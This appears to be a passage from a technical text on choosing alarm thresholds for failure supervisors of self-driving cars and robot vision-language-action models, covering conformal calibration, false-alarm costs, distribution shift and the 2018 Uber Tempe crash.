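In theory, Chow's rule settles where the threshold should be by comparing the expected penalties of answering and rejecting. If a rejection costs C_R, an error costs C_E and the prediction is wrong with probability p, answering costs pC_E on average. The supervisor should therefore reject when

p > C_R / C_E

Suppose a needless stop by a self-driving car does 1 unit of harm and a crash does 10,000. The car should stop whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 1 in 10,000. On a motorway, where stopping can itself cause a collision, a stop might do 100 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 100.

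The rule needs a score that is a trustworthy probability, even when it is tiny. Reconstruction errors and the variance of steering angles are not probabilities. One minus the largest softmax value looks like an error probability, but longer training can shrink it even when the network has not improved. For example, in a two-class network, increasing the log-odds of the predicted class by a third lowers this score from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

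Checking that an error rate is very low takes a lot of data. If n predictions with scores near the threshold include no errors, the developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate there is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 such predictions without an error.

### Setting a false-alarm rate

Developers usually choose the threshold from the false-alarm rate, because they can record plenty of normal operation but can't collect examples of every future failure. They decide how many false alarms they can accept during normal operation and set the threshold to match. The severity of a crash affects the threshold only through that decision, and the number of failures the supervisor will detect remains unknown.

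SelfOracle, the driving supervisor that scores camera images by reconstruction error, uses a fitted curve for this. The developers record the errors e from nominal driving and fit a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail:

f(e) = bᵃ eᵃ⁻¹ exp(−be) / Γ(a)

The shape a and the rate b come from the data, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total area under the curve equal 1. The threshold is the error value where the area to the right equals the target false-alarm rate.

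Suppose the fit gives a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. A 5% target gives a threshold of about 0.056, and a 1% target about 0.065. The curve also gives thresholds for target rates too small to measure directly, such as 0.086 for 1 in 10,000, but these depend heavily on the shape of the tail, where there are few data. The table shows what would happen if the errors instead followed a lognormal distribution, another common curve for positive quantities, with the same mean and variance.

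| Target false-alarm rate | Threshold from the gamma fit | Actual rate if the errors are lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.04% |

Fitting the wrong curve to the scores makes little difference when the target false-alarm rate is 5%, but at a target of 1 in 10,000 it causes about four times as many false alarms as intended. A bad fit can also set the threshold too high, as happened with SelfOracle's LSTM, which missed nine in ten failures.

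### A guaranteed error rate on accepted inputs

If the developer has labelled data, the threshold can limit errors directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that finds a threshold with a guaranteed error rate among accepted predictions:

1. The developer chooses the highest acceptable error rate r and the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee is false.
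2. The algorithm tries a threshold on m labelled inputs that the network did not train on. It counts the accepted inputs, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. It calculates an upper limit b on the true error rate. If the true rate were b, the chance of seeing only k errors or fewer would be very small.
4. If b is below r, the algorithm tries a more lenient threshold. Otherwise it tries a stricter one. It halves the range each time, so it needs about log₂ m attempts.

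The upper limit b is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Dividing δ by the number of attempts allows for the chance that one of several thresholds looks good by luck.

For the form-reading machine, there are 1,000 labelled digits, the target error rate is 2% and the allowed chance of failure is 5%. That 5% is split evenly across 10 attempts, so each is allowed 0.5%. One threshold accepts 865 digits with 10 errors. Its observed error rate is 1.2%, but the upper limit on the true rate is about 2.5%, so it doesn't qualify. A stricter threshold accepts 800 digits with 5 errors, and it qualifies because its upper limit is about 1.8%. With the stricter threshold, the clerk must check 200 digits instead of 135.

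On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while accepting almost 60% of the images. They counted a prediction as right if the correct class was among the network's top five.

This guarantee covers the error rate on accepted inputs, which is usually what users of a classifier care about. But that rate is an average, so the errors could still be concentrated in one group, such as badly written 4s. The guarantee also puts no limit on false alarms. If the score doesn't separate errors from correct predictions well, the algorithm may have to reject most correct predictions to reach the target, or may find no suitable threshold. The method also requires every input to have a right answer, which isn't the case for a steering network.

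### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration limits false alarms without assuming that the scores follow a particular curve. The developer collects n scores from nominal conditions, using data the network did not train on, and sorts them. For a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 199 scores and a target of 5%, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

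This works because, when the next nominal score is ranked together with the 199, it is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks if it comes from the same conditions. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent scores from unchanging conditions are exchangeable. The scores can have any distribution, as long as ties are rare.

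Unlike a gamma fit, the method cannot extrapolate beyond the scores in the list. A 5% target needs at least 19 scores, a 1% target needs 99, and a target of 1 in 10,000 needs 9,999. With fewer scores, k is larger than n, and no score in the list is high enough to be the threshold.

The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets a developer might have collected. With 199 scores, the false-alarm rate of any one threshold will usually be between 2.4% and 8.4%. A developer who wants more certainty can use the 195th smallest score as the threshold, which keeps the rate at or below 5% for about 97% of calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv give this second kind of guarantee, which includes an explicit chance of failure.

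Small calibration sets are common in robotics, where each score may require a full run of a physical robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds from only 20 successful runs. Its robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. With 20 scores and a 5% target, the conformal rule picks the highest score, so one odd run can determine the threshold.

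One of Seligmann and colleagues' scores, a version of Mahalanobis surprise, detected only 7% of one model's failures on a task that required precise handling of blocks, with no false alarms. The score itself was much better than that detection rate, with an average precision of 0.83 over all thresholds. On a task with a drawer, it detected 96% of the same model's failures. The researchers blame outliers in the calibration runs for some of the low detection rates.

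The supervisor also uses a second score, which measures how much the robot's planned movements change from one plan to the next, and raises an alarm if either score reaches its threshold. Each threshold is meant to flag at most 5% of successful runs, so together they could flag up to 10%. To keep the total within 5%, a developer could lower each target to 2.5%, but setting the thresholds would then take at least 39 runs.

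The "+ 1" in the formula matters most for small sets. Without it, the 95th percentile of 20 scores would be the 19th smallest, and the average false-alarm rate would be 2/21, or 9.5%. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) leave out the "+ 1" and therefore treat their false-alarm level as approximate.

### From single frames to whole runs

A supervisor with a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame would be useless in a car, because at 10 frames a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% after 20 frames and almost 100% after 200. To keep that chance at 5% over 200 independent frames, the rate per frame would have to be about 0.026%.

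Real frames are not independent, because each resembles the one before. False alarms therefore tend to come in clusters, and it is hard to calculate the rate for a whole drive from the rate per frame. This resemblance also means that frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from the next. A developer who records 199 frames in one sunny minute has far less information than 199 independent frames would provide.

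The usual solution is to treat each run as a single example. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) takes the highest score in each successful run and applies the conformal rule to those maxima. With 50 runs and a 5% target, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those 50, the chance that it triggers an alarm at any point is at most 5%.

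A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most uncertain part of a normal run. A robot's scores may be low while its arm moves through empty space and higher while it grasps a cup. A threshold that allows for the grasp may miss an unusual score earlier on. A time-varying band, a threshold that changes over the run, can allow for this. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, construct one from successful runs as follows:

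1. They divide the runs into two groups. From the first group, they calculate the mean score μ_t at each time step t.
2. They also calculate a spread σ_t, which is the largest distance from the mean at that step after they remove outlying runs.
3. For each run j in the second group, they find the largest deviation above the mean, measured in units of the spread: D_j = max (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t, where s_t is the run's score at step t and the maximum is over all steps.
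4. They choose a multiplier h that a share 1 − α of these deviations do not exceed. The threshold at step t is then μ_t + hσ_t.

Each run contributes one number, D_j, so the ranking argument applies to whole runs. Suppose h is 1.4. Early in the run, the mean is 0.10 and the spread is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.17. During the grasp, the mean is 0.30 and the spread is 0.20, so the threshold is 0.58. A score of 0.40 triggers an alarm early in the run but not during the grasp. A constant threshold of 0.58 would not trigger an alarm at either point.

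A band works only if each time step falls at roughly the same stage of the task in every run. Lee and Har use a constant threshold because a change in conditions can make the robot faster or slower. At step 40, it may still be reaching for a cup that it had already grasped by that step in the calibration runs. Seligmann and colleagues avoid a band because some of their tasks vary greatly in length. Park and colleagues extend shorter runs by repeating the final score, which makes the lengths equal but does not line up the stages of the task. A band therefore seems better suited to a factory arm that repeats one movement than to a household robot.

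### Failure detectors for robots

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models that uses such a band. These models can attempt tasks they have never trained on, but *SAFE* reports typical success rates of 30–60% on those tasks, compared with 80–90% on familiar ones. A detector trained for a single task would be of little use here, so this one is meant to work on new tasks too.

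At each time step, the detector feeds the activations from the model's last layer into a small network of one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. Unlike a surprise score, this score is trained to predict failure, using both successful and failed runs. One version adds up its outputs over time, so its score rises even in successful runs, which is a good reason to let the threshold rise too. The extra computation takes less than a millisecond per step.

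The developers tested three robot models in simulation and one of them on a real arm. They trained the detector on some tasks and held others back. In simulation, the version that did better on new tasks had an average ROC area of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. Ordinary uncertainty scores did poorly. The best one based on output probabilities reached only 0.56 on familiar tasks and 0.62 on new ones, although only two of the four simulated tests allowed such scores. On the real arm, the same version of the detector reached 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new ones.

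Run length could have distorted some of these results. In one simulator, a successful run ends as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A score that only counted time steps would separate the two perfectly. The developers avoided this by comparing all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

In one of the simulated tests, the detector flagged 40% of failures after the first time step, when the robot could hardly have made a mistake yet. It was probably responding to a difficult task or starting position. Such an early warning is still useful if the fallback is to ask for help before starting.

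The developers calibrate the band on successful runs from familiar tasks and use it on new ones. On three of the five tests, the false alarm rate for successful runs on new tasks exceeded the target. The developers suggest that scores may be distributed differently on new tasks. They also used the calibration runs to choose the detector's settings, which could make those runs look slightly better than later ones, even on familiar tasks.

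Two detectors from 2026 address a weakness in *SAFE*'s training, which labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it outside the bowl, *SAFE* is trained to classify the correct grasp as a failure too.

Park and colleagues still use one label per run, but their training compares only the most suspicious moments, pushing the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful run. It also finds the step where the score in a failed run rises most sharply and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) mark the moment of failure by hand in a small share of runs. They first train the detector on warning signs that need no labels, such as a robot that freezes or keeps changing its plan. They then label the runs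 the detector is least certain about.

The table compares both detectors with *SAFE* on new tasks, using the better version of each. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so random guessing would average 50%.

| Source | Robot model and test | Measure | *SAFE* | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | Balanced accuracy | 78% | 83% |
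| Park and colleagues | π₀, simulation | Balanced accuracy | 80% | 89% |
| Park and colleagues | π₀.₅, simulation | Balanced accuracy | 64% | 71% |
| Park and colleagues | π₀.₅, real arm, cubes | Balanced accuracy | 80% | 91% |
| Park and colleagues | π₀.₅, real arm, kitchen | Balanced accuracy | 88% | 97% |
| Ma and colleagues | π₀, simulation | ROC area, whole runs | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Ma and colleagues | π₀, simulation | ROC area, single steps | 0.77 | 0.91 |
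| Ma and colleagues | π₀-FAST, simulation | ROC area, whole runs | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Ma and colleagues | π₀-FAST, simulation | ROC area, single steps | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Ma and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | ROC area, whole runs | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Ma and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulation | ROC area, single steps | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Park and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%, which are high for a robot that has to work unattended. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show the separate rates of false alarms and missed failures. If 20% of successful runs triggered an alarm, a balanced accuracy of 83% would mean the detector caught about 86% of failures.

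Ma and colleagues found little or no benefit for OpenVLA, where both detectors were close to chance on whole runs. They suggest this is because OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare. They also trained on only three tasks and tested on seven, whereas *SAFE* used seven of the same ten tasks for training and three for testing. That may be why the older detector's ROC area for OpenVLA on new tasks was 0.73 in its developers' tests but only 0.57 here.

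Whether to score alarms by step or by run depends on the fallback. Suppose a robot misses a cup, tries again and succeeds. Ma and colleagues label the steps between the mistake and the recovery as failures but the run as a success, so an alarm during those steps is correct if scored by step and false if scored by run. A brief pause during those steps would do little harm, but ending the run would prevent a success.

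False-alarm targets and results can also use different units. Rolland and colleagues track the objects on a table and compare their movements with expert demonstrations. They set the band from whole runs but count alarms at single steps. With a 5% target, the supervisor flagged 0.2–3% of nominal steps, and with a 99% target, it flagged 10–15%. This gap, which they present as a mismatch, is partly expected because a run counts as a false alarm even if only one of its steps is above the band. Their main results after calibration are averages over targets of 80–95%. Targets that high would allow an alarm in most successful runs, so the results are for a much more sensitive supervisor than most operators would accept.

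### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Data needed | What it limits | What it does not limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma fit | Nominal scores | False alarms, if the curve fits | Misses |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm | Labelled inputs | Errors among accepted predictions | False alarms |
| Conformal threshold on single scores | Nominal scores | False alarms per input | Misses |
| Conformal threshold or band on runs | Successful runs | Successful runs with any alarm | Misses |
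| Conformal threshold on failures | Scores from failures | Misses | False alarms |

A band calibrated only on successful runs cannot limit missed failures, because the calibration includes no failures. If the supervisor scored runs at random, a conformal threshold with a 5% target would still meet its false-alarm guarantee by flagging 5% of successful runs, but it would also flag only 5% of failures. Seligmann and colleagues therefore warn that their detector offers no formal safety guarantee and that robots working near people should not rely on it alone.

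*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) limits misses instead, by applying the ranking argument to failures. With scores from 199 failures and a limit of 5%, the developer sets the threshold at the 10th lowest score. If the next failure is exchangeable with those 199, its score has a 10/200 chance of falling below the threshold. Nineteen failures are enough for a 5% limit, with the lowest score as the threshold. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects.

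Failures are hard to collect. A thousand ordinary drives may contain none, and causing them deliberately can be dangerous. A simulator can produce them safely, but the guarantee then applies to real failures only if their scores resemble those of the simulated failures. A kind of failure that never occurred in the simulator may get a low score and go undetected.

A developer with data from both successful runs and failures can check whether any threshold keeps both false alarms and misses within their limits. Suppose the threshold must be at least 0.056 to keep false alarms below 5% on the successful runs, but at most 0.050 to keep misses below 5% on the failures. No threshold satisfies both conditions, so the developer has to accept more errors of one kind or find a better score.

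### When conditions change

All these methods assume that the system will run in conditions like those of the calibration data. Suppose rain raises every reconstruction error in the earlier gamma example by 20%. The 5% threshold of 0.056 then corresponds to an error of about 0.047 in dry weather, and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. Other changes can lower the scores. A dirty lens, for example, may blur the image and make it easier to reproduce, in which case the supervisor raises fewer alarms and misses more failures, and an operator may not notice.

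The false-alarm rate can change when the mix of conditions changes, even if the calibration data included every condition. Suppose a threshold causes false alarms in 3% of dry drives and 23% of wet ones. If 10% of the calibration drives were wet, the overall rate is 5%. In a season when half the drives are wet, it is 13%.

Lee and Har tested how well thresholds work when conditions change. Their uncertainty score, which is similar to an ensemble's, measures how much the planned movements differ among a robot model and four copies of it with small random changes to the weights. They set the thresholds on successful runs in ordinary simulated scenes, then used them unchanged in 12 altered versions, with 500 runs in each. The alterations changed the objects' positions, the objects' appearance or the surroundings. Balanced accuracy averaged 76% but ranged from 61% to 91%. Lee and Har state that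 the conformal guarantee covers only successful runs in the original conditions.

One of the older methods tested shows how a threshold can fail even when the score still ranks failures above successes. This method measures how far the model's activations lie from those in successful runs. In one set of scenes with changed surroundings, its ROC area was 0.95, so it usually scored failures higher than successes. Yet its balanced accuracy was only 68%, and either its detection rate or the share of successful runs it did not flag was below 40%. The scores of both failed and successful runs had probably shifted relative to the threshold.

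Recalibration can fix this kind of fault. The developer collects successful runs in the new conditions and calculates a new threshold from them. In the rain example, the threshold would rise from 0.056 to about 0.067, and the false-alarm rate in the rain would return to 5%. The car should not use the new threshold in dry weather, because it would then miss any failure with an error between 0.056 and 0.067. Separate thresholds avoid this, provided that the car can detect which conditions it is in, for example from whether the wipers are on. Each condition then needs its own calibration data.

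An adaptive threshold changes while the system runs. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced one such method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. In a simple version with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the supervisor raises the threshold by 0.95 of a small step after each successful run with an alarm, and lowers it by 0.05 of a step after each successful run without one. One alarm offsets 19 quiet runs, so the rate settles at about 5% over time, even if the scores drift and are no longer exchangeable. It can still be far from 5% just after a sudden change.

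Updating the threshold requires knowing which runs were successful, and the fallback can make that impossible to find out. If the car stops after an alarm, nobody knows whether it would have stayed on the road. Where it is safe, the operator could let some flagged runs continue with a human ready to take over. Treating every run as successful would be worse, because if the network gradually began to fail more often, the threshold would rise with the scores and the supervisor would stop flagging the failures.

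Recalibration and adaptation don't help if the score no longer reliably ranks failures above successful runs under the new conditions. In one of Lee and Har's sets of scenes with moved objects, the five methods they compared had areas under the ROC curve between 0.37 and 0.64. At those levels, a threshold low enough to catch most failures would also stop most successful runs.

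## False alarms and what they cost

A supervisor that checks every three seconds of driving makes 1,200 checks an hour, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms. When set to a target rate of 5%, SelfOracle had an actual false-alarm rate of 4.6% in nominal driving, or about 55 false alarms an hour. When set to 1%, its actual rate was 0.2%, or about 2.4 an hour.

### Why most alarms can be false

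Precision falls when failures are rarer, as in the form-reading example. Suppose one three-second window in 10,000 comes shortly before a failure, so the car fails about once in eight hours of driving. The table combines this rate with SelfOracle's detection rates, which are 77% at the 5% setting and 56% at the 1% setting.

| Per 10,000 windows | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, on average | 0.77 | 0.56 |
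| False alarms | 460 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.17% | 2.7% |
| False alarms for each correct alarm | About 600 | About 36 |

In general, if a share π of windows precede a failure, d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

For half the alarms to be correct, false alarms must be as rare as detected failures. At a 56% detection rate, that means one false alarm every 15 hours instead of 2.4 an hour.

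A car that failed every eight hours would not be fit for the road. If failures were 100 times rarer, precision at the 1% setting would drop to about 0.03%.

At the same false-alarm rate, a supervisor that makes judgments more often raises more false alarms. *Network Anomaly Detection in Cars* (2021) gives a similar calculation for software that checks messages inside a car for signs of an attack. If a message arrives every tenth of a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.001% produces a false alarm about every 2.8 hours.

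### Why test results look better

In the SelfOracle study, precision was 28% at the 5% setting, compared with 0.17% in the example above. The main reason for the difference is that Stocco and colleagues measured precision in bad weather and darkness, where about 6% of the counted windows preceded a failure, almost 600 times the rate in the example.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect almost in isolation. The supervisor is a small network that predicts whether a car's planned path will come within a metre of another road user. In simulated dangerous scenes, 50.4% of the samples contained such a conflict. When the threshold was set to detect half of these conflicts, precision was 95%. On recordings of real driving, with the same planning system, 8.1% of the samples contained a conflict, and precision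 at the same detection rate was 63%.

The supervisor was almost as good at telling the two kinds of sample apart. Its 95% precision in the simulator implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%. At that rate, with 8.1% conflicts, the formula gives a precision of 62%, almost exactly the observed figure. With one conflict in 10,000 samples, the precision would be 0.2%.

The F₃ score, which several driving studies use to compare supervisors, can hide the problem. With precision P and detection rate R, the score is

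F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

The F₃ score gives one miss the same weight as nine false alarms. Grewal and colleagues justify this weighting by the serious consequences of missing a failure. But if half of the windows in a test precede a failure, a supervisor that raises an alarm in every window gets an F₃ of 0.91. In their results, ThirdEye scored 0.66 even though about three in four of its alarms were false.

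The score can also lead a developer to choose the wrong threshold. The table gives F₃ for SelfOracle's two settings, calculated from its benchmark results and from the example with one failure in 10,000 windows.

| Setting | Benchmark | One window in 10,000 precedes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The 5% setting is better than the 1% setting on the benchmark but worse when failures are rare. Before using F₃, a developer should therefore recalculate precision for the failure rate expected on the road.

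### Counting separate alarms

The figure of 55 an hour counts windows, but false alarms come in clusters. If a car drives through fog for a minute, the supervisor may flag 20 windows in a row, which the driver would experience as one long alarm.

Stocco and colleagues leave out repeated alarms because they assume that the first alarm starts the fallback and that repeats make no difference. Their published counts suggest that there were many repeats. One of their autoencoders raised no alarms at its 1% setting, which left 16,242 normal windows in the runs with injected weather or darkness. For the variational autoencoder at the 5% setting, only 8,649 normal windows remained. If the missing 7,593 were all repeats, the supervisor was in alarm for about 53% of normal windows, although the reported false-alarm rate was 11.9%. Each alarm would have lasted 25 seconds on average, which is plausible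 because the weather built up and cleared in 60-second cycles.

On these numbers, there were about 76 separate false alarms per hour of normal driving, compared with about 140 if every flagged window is counted (11.9% of 1,200). Clustering therefore reduces the number of interruptions but not the time spent under alarm. The earlier figures of 55 and 2.4 an hour in nominal driving are likewise upper limits on the number of separate alarms. Leaving out repeats makes most sense if the fallback ends the trip, because a car that pulls over in snow and then sets off again may stop again almost at once.

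Ayerdi and colleagues count at most one alarm per recording, for the same reason. This makes sense for deciding whether a warning came, but a recording with 50 alarms counts the same as a recording with one, so nobody can work out an hourly alarm rate from the results.

Xiong and colleagues instead count consecutive alarms as one event, and call the event false if no conflict occurs during it or in the next three seconds. At a rate of one false event every two minutes, their supervisor detected only 34–54% of the conflicts in real driving, depending on the planning system. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71–84%.

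The 50 minutes of test driving were too short to test a more practical rate, such as one false alarm an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour takes about three hours of driving without a false alarm.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, recorded ordinary drivers using driver-assistance systems and tried to predict when they would take back control. At one false alarm an hour, the best models detected 28% of the takeovers. Much of this came from signals that the driver was already braking or steering. When the researchers hid those signals and used only data from at least a second before the driver acted, the detection rate was 2% at best. This related task is harder than predicting crashes in a snowstorm, because drivers take over for many reasons, some of them impossible to see in advance, but the results show how far a detection rate can fall when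 false alarms have to be rare.

### What happens when the car reacts

The most direct effect of false alarms is lost availability. If each one stopped a car for 30 seconds, 55 alarms per hour of driving would add more than 27 minutes of stopped time, while 2.4 would add just over a minute. False alarms can also delay other vehicles. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) considers an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, where a false alarm could cause an emergency stop and hold up other flights.

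A milder reaction is more comfortable for passengers, but the effect adds up if the alarm persists. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines an object that a detector wrongly reported for 24 frames in a row. Avoiding it required moderate braking of 1.46 m/s², but over all 24 frames that braking would have slowed the car by 17.5 m/s, or about 39 mph.

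Needless braking can also be dangerous. If a car brakes hard on a motorway and the car behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the car behind needs a gap of about 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Many drivers follow more closely. The danger depends on how hard and how long the first car brakes, so a supervisor that slows the car slightly creates much less risk than one that makes an emergency stop.

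Drivers know this problem as phantom braking, in which a driver-assistance system brakes for no visible reason. These systems show what happens when false alarms control the brakes, although they are not uncertainty supervisors. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the US road safety regulator had 300 reports when it opened its investigation in 2022. Tesla released software updates early in 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The regulator closed the case in July 2026, citing the fall in reports and little demonstrated hazard. It found that the cars had stayed in their lanes and had not slowed enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

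The problem persists elsewhere. *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers filed a legal complaint about cars with automatic emergency braking that suddenly stopped without warning, once on a motorway at 100 km/h. The French transport ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults. Neither case gives a false-alarm rate, because many drivers never report a brief slowdown and nobody has counted the hours driven without one.

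### When people stop responding

If the fallback is to warn a person rather than brake the car, a false alarm can affect how that person responds to the next warning. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this happens in many workplaces. Designers set thresholds low to miss as few dangerous events as possible, so most of the alarms are false. Operators come to trust the alarms less and respond more slowly and less often. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

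Ignoring alarms can be reasonable when most of them have been false. In the example with rare failures, a driver using SelfOracle's 1% setting would sit through an average of 36 false alarms for each correct one. At the 5% setting, the average would be about 600, and the driver might switch the system off before ever getting a correct alarm. A remote helper watching several cars may also lack the time to check each alarm properly.

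Experimental evidence is mixed on how closely people's responses follow an alarm's reliability. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants looked for hazards in moving road scenes with the help of warning sounds. In the experiment that included false alarms, they ignored the sounds whether reliability was high or low. This fits the idea that false alarms make people less willing to respond, but not the simple idea that somewhat better reliability restores their trust.

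The same paper cites driving-simulator studies in which drivers responded less often or more slowly to systems with more false alarms, and others in which people responded about equally often at different false-alarm rates. False alarms had a benefit in one study, where drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a dangerous event, presumably because they kept looking for themselves.

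People trust a very reliable alarm and rely on it more, so a miss can do more damage because nobody else is watching. Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile, but a developer cannot assume that the human will remain as good a backup.

### The Tempe crash

False alarms can also affect safety before a system reaches the road, by leading its designers to limit its reactions. This happened with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car's emergency system predicted the paths of nearby objects and checked whether the car would hit them, but did not use an uncertainty score.

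The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a rule that Uber called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit, the system delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms would cause the car to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

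After the one-second delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually instead. The design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table shows what the car recorded.

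| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | The radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The system planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The system recognised an emergency and began the one-second delay |
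| 0.2 s | 40 mph | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone streaming a video. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

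The system's braking limits were a problem as well as the one-second delay. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian, too close to stop with the braking it was allowed to use. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, because the system had to increase the braking force slowly. With the faster increase that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

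The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable, since errors are normal in a system under development. But it found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. It did this because the two systems interfered with each other, not because of false alarms, but switching it off removed another layer of protection.

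Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The list does not show how many followed a false alarm.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but this is weak evidence about ordinary traffic because the cars were by then driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Better detection may have mattered more than any of these changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking with more than 4 seconds left. A system that recognises a hazard that early does not need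 an extreme manoeuvre, so a false alarm does less harm.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Many researchers think a supervisor should detect as many failures as possible because a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) notes that developers of self-driving cars often prioritize detection over precision for safety reasons. In its analysis of a car approaching a possible pedestrian, settings that detect more pedestrians also make the car more likely to stop when nobody is there.

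Low precision alone does not refute this view. At SelfOracle's 1% setting, the chance of a failure is 1 in 10,000 before an alarm and about 1 in 37 after one. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, stopping was worthwhile at any chance above 1 in 10,000. The chance after an alarm is far above that threshold, so stopping is well worthwhile even though about 36 of every 37 stops are unnecessary.

The answer can change when stops are more harmful. The table gives the expected harm per 10,000 windows, assuming that a crash does 10,000 units of harm and every correct alarm prevents a crash. It leaves out the small harm done by correct stops.

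| Harm from a needless stop | No supervisor | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10,000 | 2,760 | 4,420 |
| 100 units, as on a motorway | 10,000 | 48,300 | 6,400 |

If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, the 5% setting is best because it misses fewer failures. If it does 100 units, the 5% setting is almost five times as harmful as having no supervisor, while the 1% setting still helps. Making failures 100 times rarer has the same effect as making stops 100 times more harmful. Accepting many false alarms therefore makes the most sense for a system that fails often and can stop safely, such as a slow delivery robot, and the least sense for a reliable self-driving car on a fast road.

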